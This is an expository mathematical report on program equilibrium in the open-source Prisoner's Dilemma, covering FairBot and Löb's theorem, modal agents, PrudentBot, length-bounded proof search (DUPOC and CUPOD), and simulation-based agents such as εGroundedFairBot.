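Vladimir Slepnev posed this problem as a puzzle on LessWrong in 2010. In a warm-up version, a program searches for a proof that it will output 1. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't. Some readers expected 0, reasoning that working out the program's output requires first working out its output, and so on without end. In the main puzzle, each of two programs cooperates if it proves that both will output the same value. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this condition is logically equivalent to FairBot's.

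Slepnev tentatively, and correctly, suggested that the first program outputs 1 and that the other two cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit him with the proof that two FairBots cooperate, and they built a more general theory on that proof at a workshop in 2013.

### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

*For any sentence φ, if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.*

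The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA can prove φ, then φ is true". This holds for every φ because PA is sound, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only when it can also prove φ. When φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1. Levine notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

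Now let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA can prove each of the following lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This follows from the two programs' code, since each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each one.
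3. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each program eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both output C. Since neither can be exploited, they form a program equilibrium.

Line 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, "if this is provable, then it is true". PA usually can't prove such a sentence, because it can't prove its own soundness. It can prove line 3 without a proof of soundness, because the line follows from the FairBots' code. If a proof exists, the FairBots would find it and act on it.

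### Why there is no infinite regress

One might expect a proof of cooperation to go on forever, with the first FairBot proving that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on. The proof of Löb's theorem shows how PA avoids this. It uses a sentence that refers to itself, which a logician can construct in much the same way as a programmer writes a program that contains its own source code. For the FairBots, the sentence is:

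*L: If PA proves L, then both FairBots cooperate.*

The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose that PA proves L. A proof is a finite text that PA can check, so PA also proves that L is provable.
2. From L and "L is provable", PA can derive that both FairBots cooperate. So if L is provable, their cooperation is provable too.
3. If their cooperation is provable, the FairBots find the proof and cooperate. So if L is provable, both FairBots cooperate.
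4. Step 3 is exactly what L states, and PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself. PA therefore proves L, without having to suppose anything.
5. Since PA proves L, it also proves that L is provable. Together these imply that both FairBots cooperate.

Bailitis lists the four general facts about provability that this argument uses. One guarantees that sentences like L exist. Another is that if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. The only fact the argument needs about the two programs is that a proof of cooperation would make both cooperate. The argument therefore takes finitely many lines, with no need to trace the programs' searches step by step.

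The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection. Suppose PA proved that both FairBots defect. To conclude that they do, PA would also have to rule out a proof that they cooperate, because a FairBot defects only when there is no such proof. Having both proofs would make PA inconsistent, but PA can't prove that it is consistent.

### Different languages and different axioms

The derivation doesn't require the two FairBots to have the same text. A difference such as an added comment or another programming language makes two CliqueBots defect against each other, but it doesn't affect this derivation as long as PA can prove what each program does.

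The two programs can even use different proof systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that the systems share a common core for which Löb's theorem holds. Each system must be able to prove everything the core proves, and the core must be able to prove that they can. The derivation then works within the core, so both programs find the result.

Even two systems that contradict each other can meet this condition. One FairBot might search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate because both systems include PA. But the second system is unsound, so its FairBot can be exploited. For example, a program might cooperate only if it finds a PA proof that 0 = 1. No such proof exists, so the program never cooperates. The false axiom implies that the proof does exist, so this FairBot finds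 a proof that the program cooperates, and cooperates with it.

The argument for cooperation fails if two systems share no suitable core. Designers who use proofs therefore need to agree on some logic, but their programs don't have to match character for character.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues generalised FairBot to a class of players called modal agents. A formula determines what a modal agent does. The formula can refer to the opponent's choices against this agent and against certain simpler agents, but only inside statements about what is provable. It can combine these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". FairBot's formula, for instance, is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot), where □ means "it is provable that".

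If PA can prove, for each opponent, that two programs make the same choice against it, then every modal agent treats the two programs alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it defects against reworded versions of itself.

Ignoring the opponent's wording can also be a weakness. JustBot, another example from the paper, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot behaves the same as FairBot against modal agents, and none of them can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text would exploit JustBot.

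### Computing the outcome of a match

Modal agents may search forever, yet an observer who has their formulas can work out in finitely many steps what they will do. The method evaluates the formulas at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, using one rule:

*□φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level.*

There are no levels below 0, so every statement of the form □φ is true at level 0, including □(0 = 1). Level 0 therefore describes what the agents would do if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. Level 1 describes what they would do if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. Since PA is sound, neither describes what actually happens. The real outcome is the one the levels eventually settle on.

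One example of the method is a match from Arbital's *Modal combat* between FairBot and a program we can call InverseBot, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

| Level | Is it provable that InverseBot cooperates? | Is it provable that FairBot cooperates? | FairBot | InverseBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | C | D |
| 1 | No | Yes | D | D |
| 2 | No | No | D | C |
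| 3 and above | No | No | D | C |

At level 0 everything is provable, so FairBot cooperates and InverseBot defects. At level 1, "InverseBot cooperates" is no longer provable, because it was false at level 0, so FairBot switches to defecting. "FairBot cooperates" was true at level 0, so it is still provable and InverseBot continues to defect. At level 2, "FairBot cooperates" is no longer provable, because FairBot defected at level 1, so InverseBot switches to cooperating. Nothing changes after that, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while InverseBot cooperates and gets −1.

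The truth values always settle. A statement □φ can change only once, from true to false, because a level where φ fails remains below all later levels. If no such statement changes from one level to the next, none changes later. A match whose formulas contain m different statements of this form therefore settles by level m. The match above has two and settles at level 2.

If a modal agent cooperates at every level, PA can prove that it cooperates, and otherwise PA can't. Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0, so they cooperate at level 1, and so on, which agrees with the derivation from Löb's theorem. InverseBot does cooperate with FairBot, but PA can't prove it because InverseBot defects at levels 0 and 1.

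This method comes from Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, which describes what PA can prove about provability. According to *Provability Logic*, Krister Segerberg found a decision procedure for GL in 1971 without knowing of its connection to arithmetic. *A primer on provability logic* explains that a pair of formulas that refer to each other, such as FairBot's and InverseBot's, has only one solution, up to provable equivalence, which a program can compute. Deciding arbitrary GL formulas may take a very long time, but two of the researchers who developed modal agents wrote a program fast enough to check every example in their paper.

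None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, because the observer starts from formulas, not arbitrary source code. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program follows FairBot's formula. For example, a program that runs M on w and then acts as FairBot follows the formula only if M stops. The language of modal agents also can't express "the opponent cooperates with every program that can't be exploited", because that is a statement about all programs and GL has no quantifiers. Nor can it refer to the opponent's text or running time. A tournament that accepted only modal formulas could compute every result, but it would exclude most of the programs in this report.

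### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue, because not every CooperateBot is like a person who deserves a favour. Their example is somebody with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could mutate and put this person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus. A player who cares what happens to the other side has different payoffs, and may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

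They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "opponent_source outputs C when given my_source"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent_source defects when given DefectBot's source":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The two checks give these results:

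| Opponent | Does PA prove that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Does PA+1 prove that it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | D |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | D |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | C |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | C |

PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and does as well as FairBot against the other three. Like FairBot, it can't be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit modal agents, so the players couldn't both do better even if they switched programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium.

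PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program because a modal agent that checks only its own match can't provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. Every check the agent can make on FairBot's choice in their match then gives the same result as it would for CooperateBot, so the agent can tell the two apart only by checking a different match.

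### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, a system has to show that no such proof exists in PA. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. The system therefore has to prove that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

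FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything is provable, and defects from level 1 upwards. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because it can prove only what holds at every level, but PA+1 can, because it can prove whatever holds from level 1 upwards.

If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, its second check against FairBot would succeed at level 0 but fail from level 1 onwards. PrudentBot would then defect from level 1 and FairBot from level 2, so the real outcome would be mutual defection. Two copies of this weaker PrudentBot would defect against each other for the same reason.

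PA+1 is also too weak for some opponents. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent, here called TwoStepBot, that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that the opponent cooperates. TwoStepBot cooperates with copies of itself and can't be exploited, but PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 can't prove that TwoStepBot's search fails against DefectBot. To prove this, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. A version of PrudentBot that used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would cooperate with TwoStepBot.

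Using a stronger proof system for the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable, but no single system is enough for it to cooperate with every variant of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues describe an infinite series of these variants that use increasingly strong proof systems. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will, past some point in the series, not reach mutual cooperation with any of the variants.

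No agent is best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. TrollBot is unlikely to appear in a real contest, and the researchers consider PrudentBot good enough against the opponents one might expect to meet. Still, they found no satisfactory definition of an optimal modal agent, and a later commenter on the Arbital page doubts that a deeply useful one exists.

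### Searches that never end

FairBot is defined to return D if there is no proof, but no algorithm can always do this. Such an algorithm would always stop and would cooperate exactly when its opponent does, which SpoilerBot makes impossible.

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement is provable. If a program that never stops counts as defecting, an ordinary program can act as FairBot or PrudentBot without an oracle. When this FairBot meets its SpoilerBot, both run forever, and a referee who waits for their moves never gets one. InverseBot can't be an ordinary program under this rule, because it has to output C (cooperate) when its search fails.

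Even when a proof exists, trying every text in order is too slow to be practical. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^100 texts of 50 characters. A player that has to make a move must therefore stop searching at some maximum length, and two such players will cooperate only if a proof that they cooperate fits within their limits.

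## What is lost when the proof search has to stop?

The simplest way to make FairBot always stop is to limit the length of the proofs it tries. Critch studied this version in 2016. Critch and colleagues later called it DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", where k is the limit in characters. They paired it with CUPOD(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection":

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent_source):
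    for each text t of at most k characters:
        if t is a valid proof that "opponent_source outputs C when given my_source":
            return C
    return D

CUPOD(k)(opponent_source):
    for each text t of at most k characters:
        if t is a valid proof that "opponent_source outputs D when given my_source":
            return D
    return C
```

Both programs always stop, because they have only finitely many texts of at most k characters to check. We assume again that the proof system is sound. DUPOC(k) then cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it. CUPOD(k) defects only against opponents that defect against it, so it never exploits anybody, but others can exploit it.

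The limit can change the outcome even against the simplest opponents. In this table, the program named on the left moves first in each pair:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC(10)** | D, C | D, D |
| **DUPOC(10^9)** | C, C | D, D |
| **CUPOD(10)** | C, C | C, D |
| **CUPOD(10^9)** | C, C | D, D |

DefectBot's code makes its defection obvious. But a proof has to include the statement it proves, and "DefectBot outputs D when given CUPOD(10)'s source" is longer than ten characters, so CUPOD(10) finds no proof, cooperates and gets −1. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write a fully rigorous proof in less than a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. CUPOD(10^9) finds this proof and defects.

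### Löb's theorem with a length limit

When DUPOC(k) meets a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem settled whether two copies of FairBot cooperate, but it doesn't limit the length of the proof, while Critch's version does. Here □ₖφ means "there is a proof of φ with at most k characters", and p(k) is a statement about a number k.

*If the proof system proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold K for which it proves "for every k above K, p(k)".*

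The theorem relies on four properties of the proof system:

1. It can express every computable function.
2. It can write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does.
3. It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
4. It can check its own proofs at a reasonable cost. For any proof of n characters, there is another proof, of at most E(n) characters, that the first one is valid. E must grow slowly enough that E(n) stays far below k when n is a fixed multiple of log k.

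Critch and colleagues assume that E(n) is at most a constant c times n, because in realistic proof systems a computer can check a proof in time proportional to its length.

For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". The system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) from the code, because a proof of at most k characters would be on DUPOC's list. By the theorem, DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself for every k above some threshold. The proof again uses a sentence that refers to itself, but this time with a length limit:

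*L(k): If L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself.*

1. Suppose that L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. Then another proof, of at most c√k characters, shows that this proof is valid.
2. Together, the two prove that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself. The combined proof has about (1 + c)√k characters, plus a few multiples of log k. For large k, that is less than k.
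3. DUPOC(k) would find such a proof and cooperate. This establishes L(k), and it does so for all large k at once, with a single general proof of some fixed length.
4. To prove L(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a few lines that insert the number k into the general proof. They take about log k characters, so for large k the total is less than √k.
5. So L(k) does have a proof of at most √k characters. It follows from L(k) that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself.

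A higher limit helps because of step 4, where the available space grows much faster than the space needed to write down the limit. For example, writing 10^9 takes ten characters, while its square root leaves room for more than 31,000.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC(k), so none gets more than 2 against it, and two copies that cooperate form a program equilibrium. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what DUPOC(k) does against itself. About 95% expected the search to run out and the program to defect, most commonly because of the apparent infinite regress.

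### Why CUPOD defects against itself

Unfortunately, the same theorem also implies that CUPOD(k) defects against a copy of itself for large k, even though it defects only when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Let p(k) now be "CUPOD(k) defects against a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects. The system can therefore again prove □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the theorem gives p(k) for large k.

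The corresponding argument fails for FairBot because it defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, whereas CUPOD defects when it finds a proof of defection. An outcome is self-fulfilling when a proof of it brings it about, whether or not anybody wants it. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. They advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to become more like DUPOC first.

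Such arguments are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they give its cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If there were a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects, a few more lines would therefore prove "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID(k) would find that proof and defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and the argument uses no facts about the opponent.

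### Different programs and different limits

Cooperation doesn't require identical code or equal limits. If one player's limit is m and the other's is n, a proof about the second player has to include the number n, which might have more than m digits. Critch therefore lets each player's limit increase with the length of the opponent's code. If checking takes the time that Critch and colleagues assume, the limit only has to grow slightly faster than linearly with that length. Any two players that cooperate whenever they find a proof within these limits will cooperate with each other if m and n are both large enough.

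Critch and colleagues also give a version for players that randomise. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 for q = 0.9. If their random choices are independent, it is at least q², or 0.81.

### How large is large enough?

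Nobody has worked out an explicit threshold for DUPOC. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks for a bound on how much longer the proof of the conclusion in Löb's theorem can be than the proof of the premise. An explicit bound would show how much proof search is enough for cooperation, while the current argument shows only that some amount is. Levine suggests starting with two particular programs and a weak proof system, and recording the smallest search limit k at which they cooperate.

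For one concrete proof system, called S, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version of the fourth assumed property, in which E(n) grows no faster than n^16. They also showed that the theorem still holds under this bound, because the argument only involves checking proofs that are very short compared with k. But the bound has little practical use, since (log₂ k)^16 is larger than k until k reaches about 10^32. Cooperation may begin at a much smaller limit, but this bound doesn't prove it.

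### The time a search takes

Critch and colleagues define the search to go through all texts in alphabetical order, with 100 possible characters. There are about 100^k texts of at most k characters, so even CUPOD(10), which can't prove anything useful, has to check about 10^20 texts. At a billion texts per second, that would take more than 3,000 years. Oesterheld used this running time to argue that programs should run each other instead.

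Critch and colleagues reply that the search can check proofs in any order, because the bounded Löb theorem depends only on which proofs exist. If the search starts with the proof that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, both copies find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. They argue that prioritizing such proofs, which cut short the loop of programs reasoning about each other, can make the search faster than mutual simulation.

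This works if the designers know in advance roughly which proof they will need. For less predictable opponents, Critch and colleagues would use the search methods of proof assistants such as Coq, and they accept that more variety in the programs makes verification slower. They conjecture that two DUPOC programs, perhaps with some differences in their code, could finish a match and cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but they leave this as an open problem.

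A better search order does not shorten a search that fails. DefectBot never cooperates, so DUPOC(k) has to check every text on its list before it defects. A designer could shorten some of these searches by having DUPOC(k) also look for a proof that the opponent defects. Because the system is sound, such a proof would show that no proof of cooperation exists, and the program could stop early. But if the opponent's code is so complicated that neither proof fits within the limit, the search still has to run to the end.

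### What a failed search leaves open

When DUPOC(k) finds no proof, the opponent may be a defector, or it may cooperate but proving so takes more than k characters. The search can't distinguish these cases, so the program returns the default action in its last line. DUPOC(10) defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, and CUPOD(10) cooperates with both.

The default therefore determines which player is worse off when the opponent's code is too hard to analyse. Such an opponent gets −1 against DUPOC if it cooperates, and 3 against CUPOD if it defects. Each agent also has a SpoilerBot, a program built to do the opposite of what that agent does. DUPOC defects against its SpoilerBot and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates with its own and gets −1.

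A failed search also causes trouble for anybody who wants to predict the program that ran it. To predict that DUPOC(k) will defect, an opponent has to prove that no text of at most k characters is a proof of a certain statement. Such a proof always exists, because there are finitely many texts to check, but it may not fit within k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot:

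```
AntiBot(opponent_source):
    for each text t of at most k characters:
        if t is a valid proof that "AntiBot outputs D when given AntiBot's source":
            return C
    return D
```

Suppose AntiBot reads its own source code and finds a proof that it outputs D. It then outputs C, so the proved statement is false, which is impossible in a sound system. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot outputs D. So "AntiBot outputs D when given AntiBot's source" is true but has no proof of at most k characters. Some failed searches of this length therefore have no proof of failure short enough to leave room, within k characters, for the conclusion that AntiBot defects. If every failed search had one that short, this statement would have a proof of at most k characters.

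AntiBot is a bounded version of ContraryBot, which made a true statement unprovable at any length. AntiBot's defection is provable, but only by a proof longer than the search allows. Logicians use a similar sentence to study the length of proofs. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives it as "I have no T-proof of length ≤ m", where T is the proof system.

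### A match that depends on an open question

AntiBot exists only to make this point, but the same difficulty can leave the outcome of an ordinary-looking match unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everybody except CUPOD(k):

```
CupodTrollBot(opponent_source):
    for each text t of at most k characters:
        if t is a valid proof that "opponent_source is the text of CUPOD(k)":
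            return D
    return C
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot plays against DUPOC(k). DUPOC's source code differs from CUPOD's, so there is no proof that they match, and CupodTrollBot cooperates whatever k is. DUPOC(k) will cooperate too if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so DUPOC(k) has to prove that a search with the same limit as its own finds nothing.

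The proof system can easily show that the two texts differ, so a proof that they are the same would give a contradiction within a few more lines. DUPOC could therefore prove that the search fails if it could prove, briefly enough, that the system has no contradiction of about k characters. Conversely, Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC(k) finds its proof, the system can prove in only slightly more than k characters that it contains no contradiction of almost k characters.

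Nobody knows whether such short proofs of consistency exist. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of n characters ends in a contradiction. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long a system's own proof of Con(n) has to be. Friedman proved that it needs at least n^ε characters, for some ε above 0. A later result showed that a proof of length polynomial in n is always enough. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) credits this upper bound to Pudlák and states both bounds for Peano Arithmetic. The bounds allow a proof of about n characters, which DUPOC needs, but don't guarantee that one exists.

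These bounds also explain why the proof that DUPOC cooperates with itself is so much shorter. One general proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. If one general proof covered Con(n) for every n, each case would also take only about log n characters, which is below Friedman's lower bound. So no such general proof exists, which is another way to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

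If DUPOC's proof fits within its limit, DUPOC and CupodTrollBot both cooperate and get 2. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. CupodTrollBot's designer could avoid this risk by comparing the texts directly, as CliqueBot does. The new program would make the same choices, but for large k DUPOC could prove that the new program cooperates by checking that the two texts differ.

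Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. They settled 69 of them for large k, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. They also show that a bounded PrudentBot exists, which answers a question from Critch and colleagues. But PrudentBot needs to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and if the opponent is DUPOC, this means proving that a search fails. Whether the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, or even with itself, depends on the same open question. The original PrudentBot avoided the problem by using a stronger proof system, PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues note that with a length limit, the only remedy is a larger limit.

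### DUPOC against CUPOD

The match between DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) might also depend on consistency, since each player's default matters to the other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. Exchanging C and D in the code of one program gives the other, which suggests that they should play opposite moves. But Critch and colleagues pointed out that the exchange doesn't change the proof-checking routine, which might treat C and D differently.

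Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by constructing a proof system in which the exchange works everywhere. Their system S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. Its single additional axiom is that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The outcome then follows in a few steps.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two symbols throughout. The result is also a valid proof, and it has the same length. So a statement has a proof of at most k characters exactly if the exchanged statement does.
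2. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that "CUPOD(k) outputs C when given DUPOC(k)'s source". CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that "DUPOC(k) outputs D when given CUPOD(k)'s source". Exchanging C and D turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD would output D although DUPOC had just proved that it outputs C. That is impossible in a sound system.
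4. So both searches fail, and both programs follow their defaults. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

This holds for every k, not only large ones. It also shows that two copies of CUPOD(k) do not form a program equilibrium when k is large, because they get 0 each and either player could get 3 by switching to DUPOC(k).

The argument depends on how Duclaux and colleagues built S. They include the additional axiom in both orders so that swapping C and D never makes a proof longer. They also needed a special way to refer to programs inside proofs, because a plain number encoding DUPOC's text would stay the same under the swap. In a system that defines C as 0 and D as 1, step 1 fails because the axioms of arithmetic treat 0 and 1 differently. Soundness would still rule out CUPOD exploiting DUPOC. But for the two programs to make the same move, one would need a short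 proof that the other's search fails, and the symmetry argument could no longer rule out such a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote all these results in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Lean and the library of logic they used therefore needs to examine only ten definitions. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can check its own proofs with limited resources, which Critch had assumed. The searches would take far too long to run, so the code proves what the programs would do instead of playing the matches.

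### Who should supply the proof?

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the systems Pudlák considers, a computer can check a given proof in time polynomial in its length, and Critch and colleagues say that for realistic systems the time is proportional to the length. A proof of 1,000 characters is therefore quick to check, but a search in alphabetical order might try around 100^1000 texts before reaching it.

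The opponent's designer can often find the proof more easily, since the designer knows why the program works. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* for a similar situation, running a program from an untrusted source. The program's author attaches a proof that the program follows certain safety rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

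In a program game, a designer could put a proof that the program cooperates in a comment. DUPOC would check that proof first and search for its own only if the attached one was invalid. This changes the order of the search but not its result, so the bounded Löb theorem still applies. It also doesn't require trusting the opponent's designer, because a defector can't attach a valid proof that it cooperates, and checking an invalid one takes only a little time. Because the comment is part of the source code, the proof has to be about a program that contains the proof itself. The designer can handle this by proving that the program makes the same choice whatever the comment contains.

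The argument for cooperation between two DUPOCs assumes that *any* proof within the limit would make them cooperate. If DUPOC did no search of its own and defected when no valid proof was attached, only the attached proof would count, and the designers would need another argument to show that the two programs accept each other's proofs.

Critch and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for human institutions, called a "cooperative affidavit". Two institutions inspect each other and confirm that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. They then sign a document that predicts their cooperation and attach the inspection records. The document works only because both institutions are already disposed to act on the prediction, since it is not a contract and provides no means of enforcement. Critch and colleagues offer it as an analogy, and its reasoning follows a simpler proof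 of Löb's theorem that they conjecture but have not found.

A designer who expects a program to face DUPOC has a reason to make it easy to verify, with or without an attached proof. DUPOC defects against "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC but gets −1, because DUPOC can't prove that CUPOD will cooperate and so defects. Critch and colleagues add that DUPOC rewards programs that themselves reward verifiable cooperation, and they ask when a population containing DUPOCs would become made up entirely of such programs.

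Duclaux and colleagues simulated a small case. They started with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in 1,000 random mixtures, and let the programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Two of the pairings depend on the open question about consistency, so they simulated both possibilities. When they assumed that DUPOC's proofs don't fit within the limit in those matches, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. In 955 of them, it shared the final population with CooperateBot and a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. When they assumed that the proofs do fit, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The payoffs left out the computation needed to search for proofs, which would have counted against only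 DUPOC and CUPOD.

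## What can be achieved by running the other program?

A player that runs its opponent's program can see what it does without having to prove anything about it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this works even for large neural networks, whose outputs may be impossible to prove anything about. The simplest such player runs the opponent and copies its move:

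```
CopyBot(opponent_source):
    return the output of opponent_source when given my_source
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. No deterministic opponent can exploit it, because it always makes the same move as its opponent. Oesterheld told Filan that CopyBot would also work well for a player who submits first. The second designer can then read CopyBot and see that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0.

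Two such programs run each other forever, so both count as defecting and get 0. This isn't an equilibrium, since either player could get 2 by submitting CooperateBot instead.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

A step limit ends the regress, but the program then needs a default move for when time runs out:

```
StepBot(T, default)(opponent_source):
    run opponent_source on my_source for at most T steps
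    if the run stopped with an output:
        return that output
    else:
        return default
```

Suppose two StepBots meet, and each simulates the other for up to its limit of a million steps. The simulated program's own simulation takes a million steps, and it needs a few more to return an answer. So neither simulation finishes in time, and both players make their default moves. If one StepBot's limit is much higher, it can run the other to the end and copy its default move, so both make that move.

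If the default is C, two StepBots cooperate, but a defector can exploit them by stalling:

```
StallBot(opponent_source):
    count from 1 to 10^12
    return D
```

StepBot gives up long before StallBot finishes counting, so it cooperates and gets −1 while StallBot gets 3. StallBot's designer doesn't need to know the limit, because a program can read it in StepBot's source code and count longer. If the default is D, stalling gains nothing. But two StepBots then defect against each other, so they gain nothing from running each other.

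A commenter on the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, called "gas", which it shares with any program it runs. This also ends the regress. But a program that can check its allowance can tell a simulation from the real match, where the allowance is full, so it could cooperate in simulations and defect in the match.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the same problem in a simpler setting. A device shows two agents a simulation of their match, but the simulated agents see no simulation. Any agent that sees a simulation can therefore conclude that its choice is real and can no longer influence the opponent, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

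### εGroundedFairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed ending the regress at random:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return the output of opponent_source when given my_source
```

Let ε be 0.05. When two copies meet, each run has a 5% chance of returning C immediately, and otherwise it starts another run. The probability that the chain goes beyond n runs is 0.95^n, which is about 0.6% for n = 100 and approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run returns C, the run before it copies that C, and so on back to the program in the real match. So both players always cooperate, even though their programs use random numbers. Each player's chain has an average of 1/ε = 20 runs, including the real program.

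To see whether a player could gain by submitting something else, note that the payoffs in our table follow a simple rule. A player gets 3 if the opponent cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating. Suppose player 1 submits a program that outputs C with probability p when it reads εGroundedFairBot. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and player 1 expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

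If ε is below 2/3, this payoff increases with p and reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1, so two copies of εGroundedFairBot form a program equilibrium. At exactly ε = 2/3, every program earns 2, so they still form an equilibrium, but a program loses nothing by defecting. Above 2/3, DefectBot earns more than 2.

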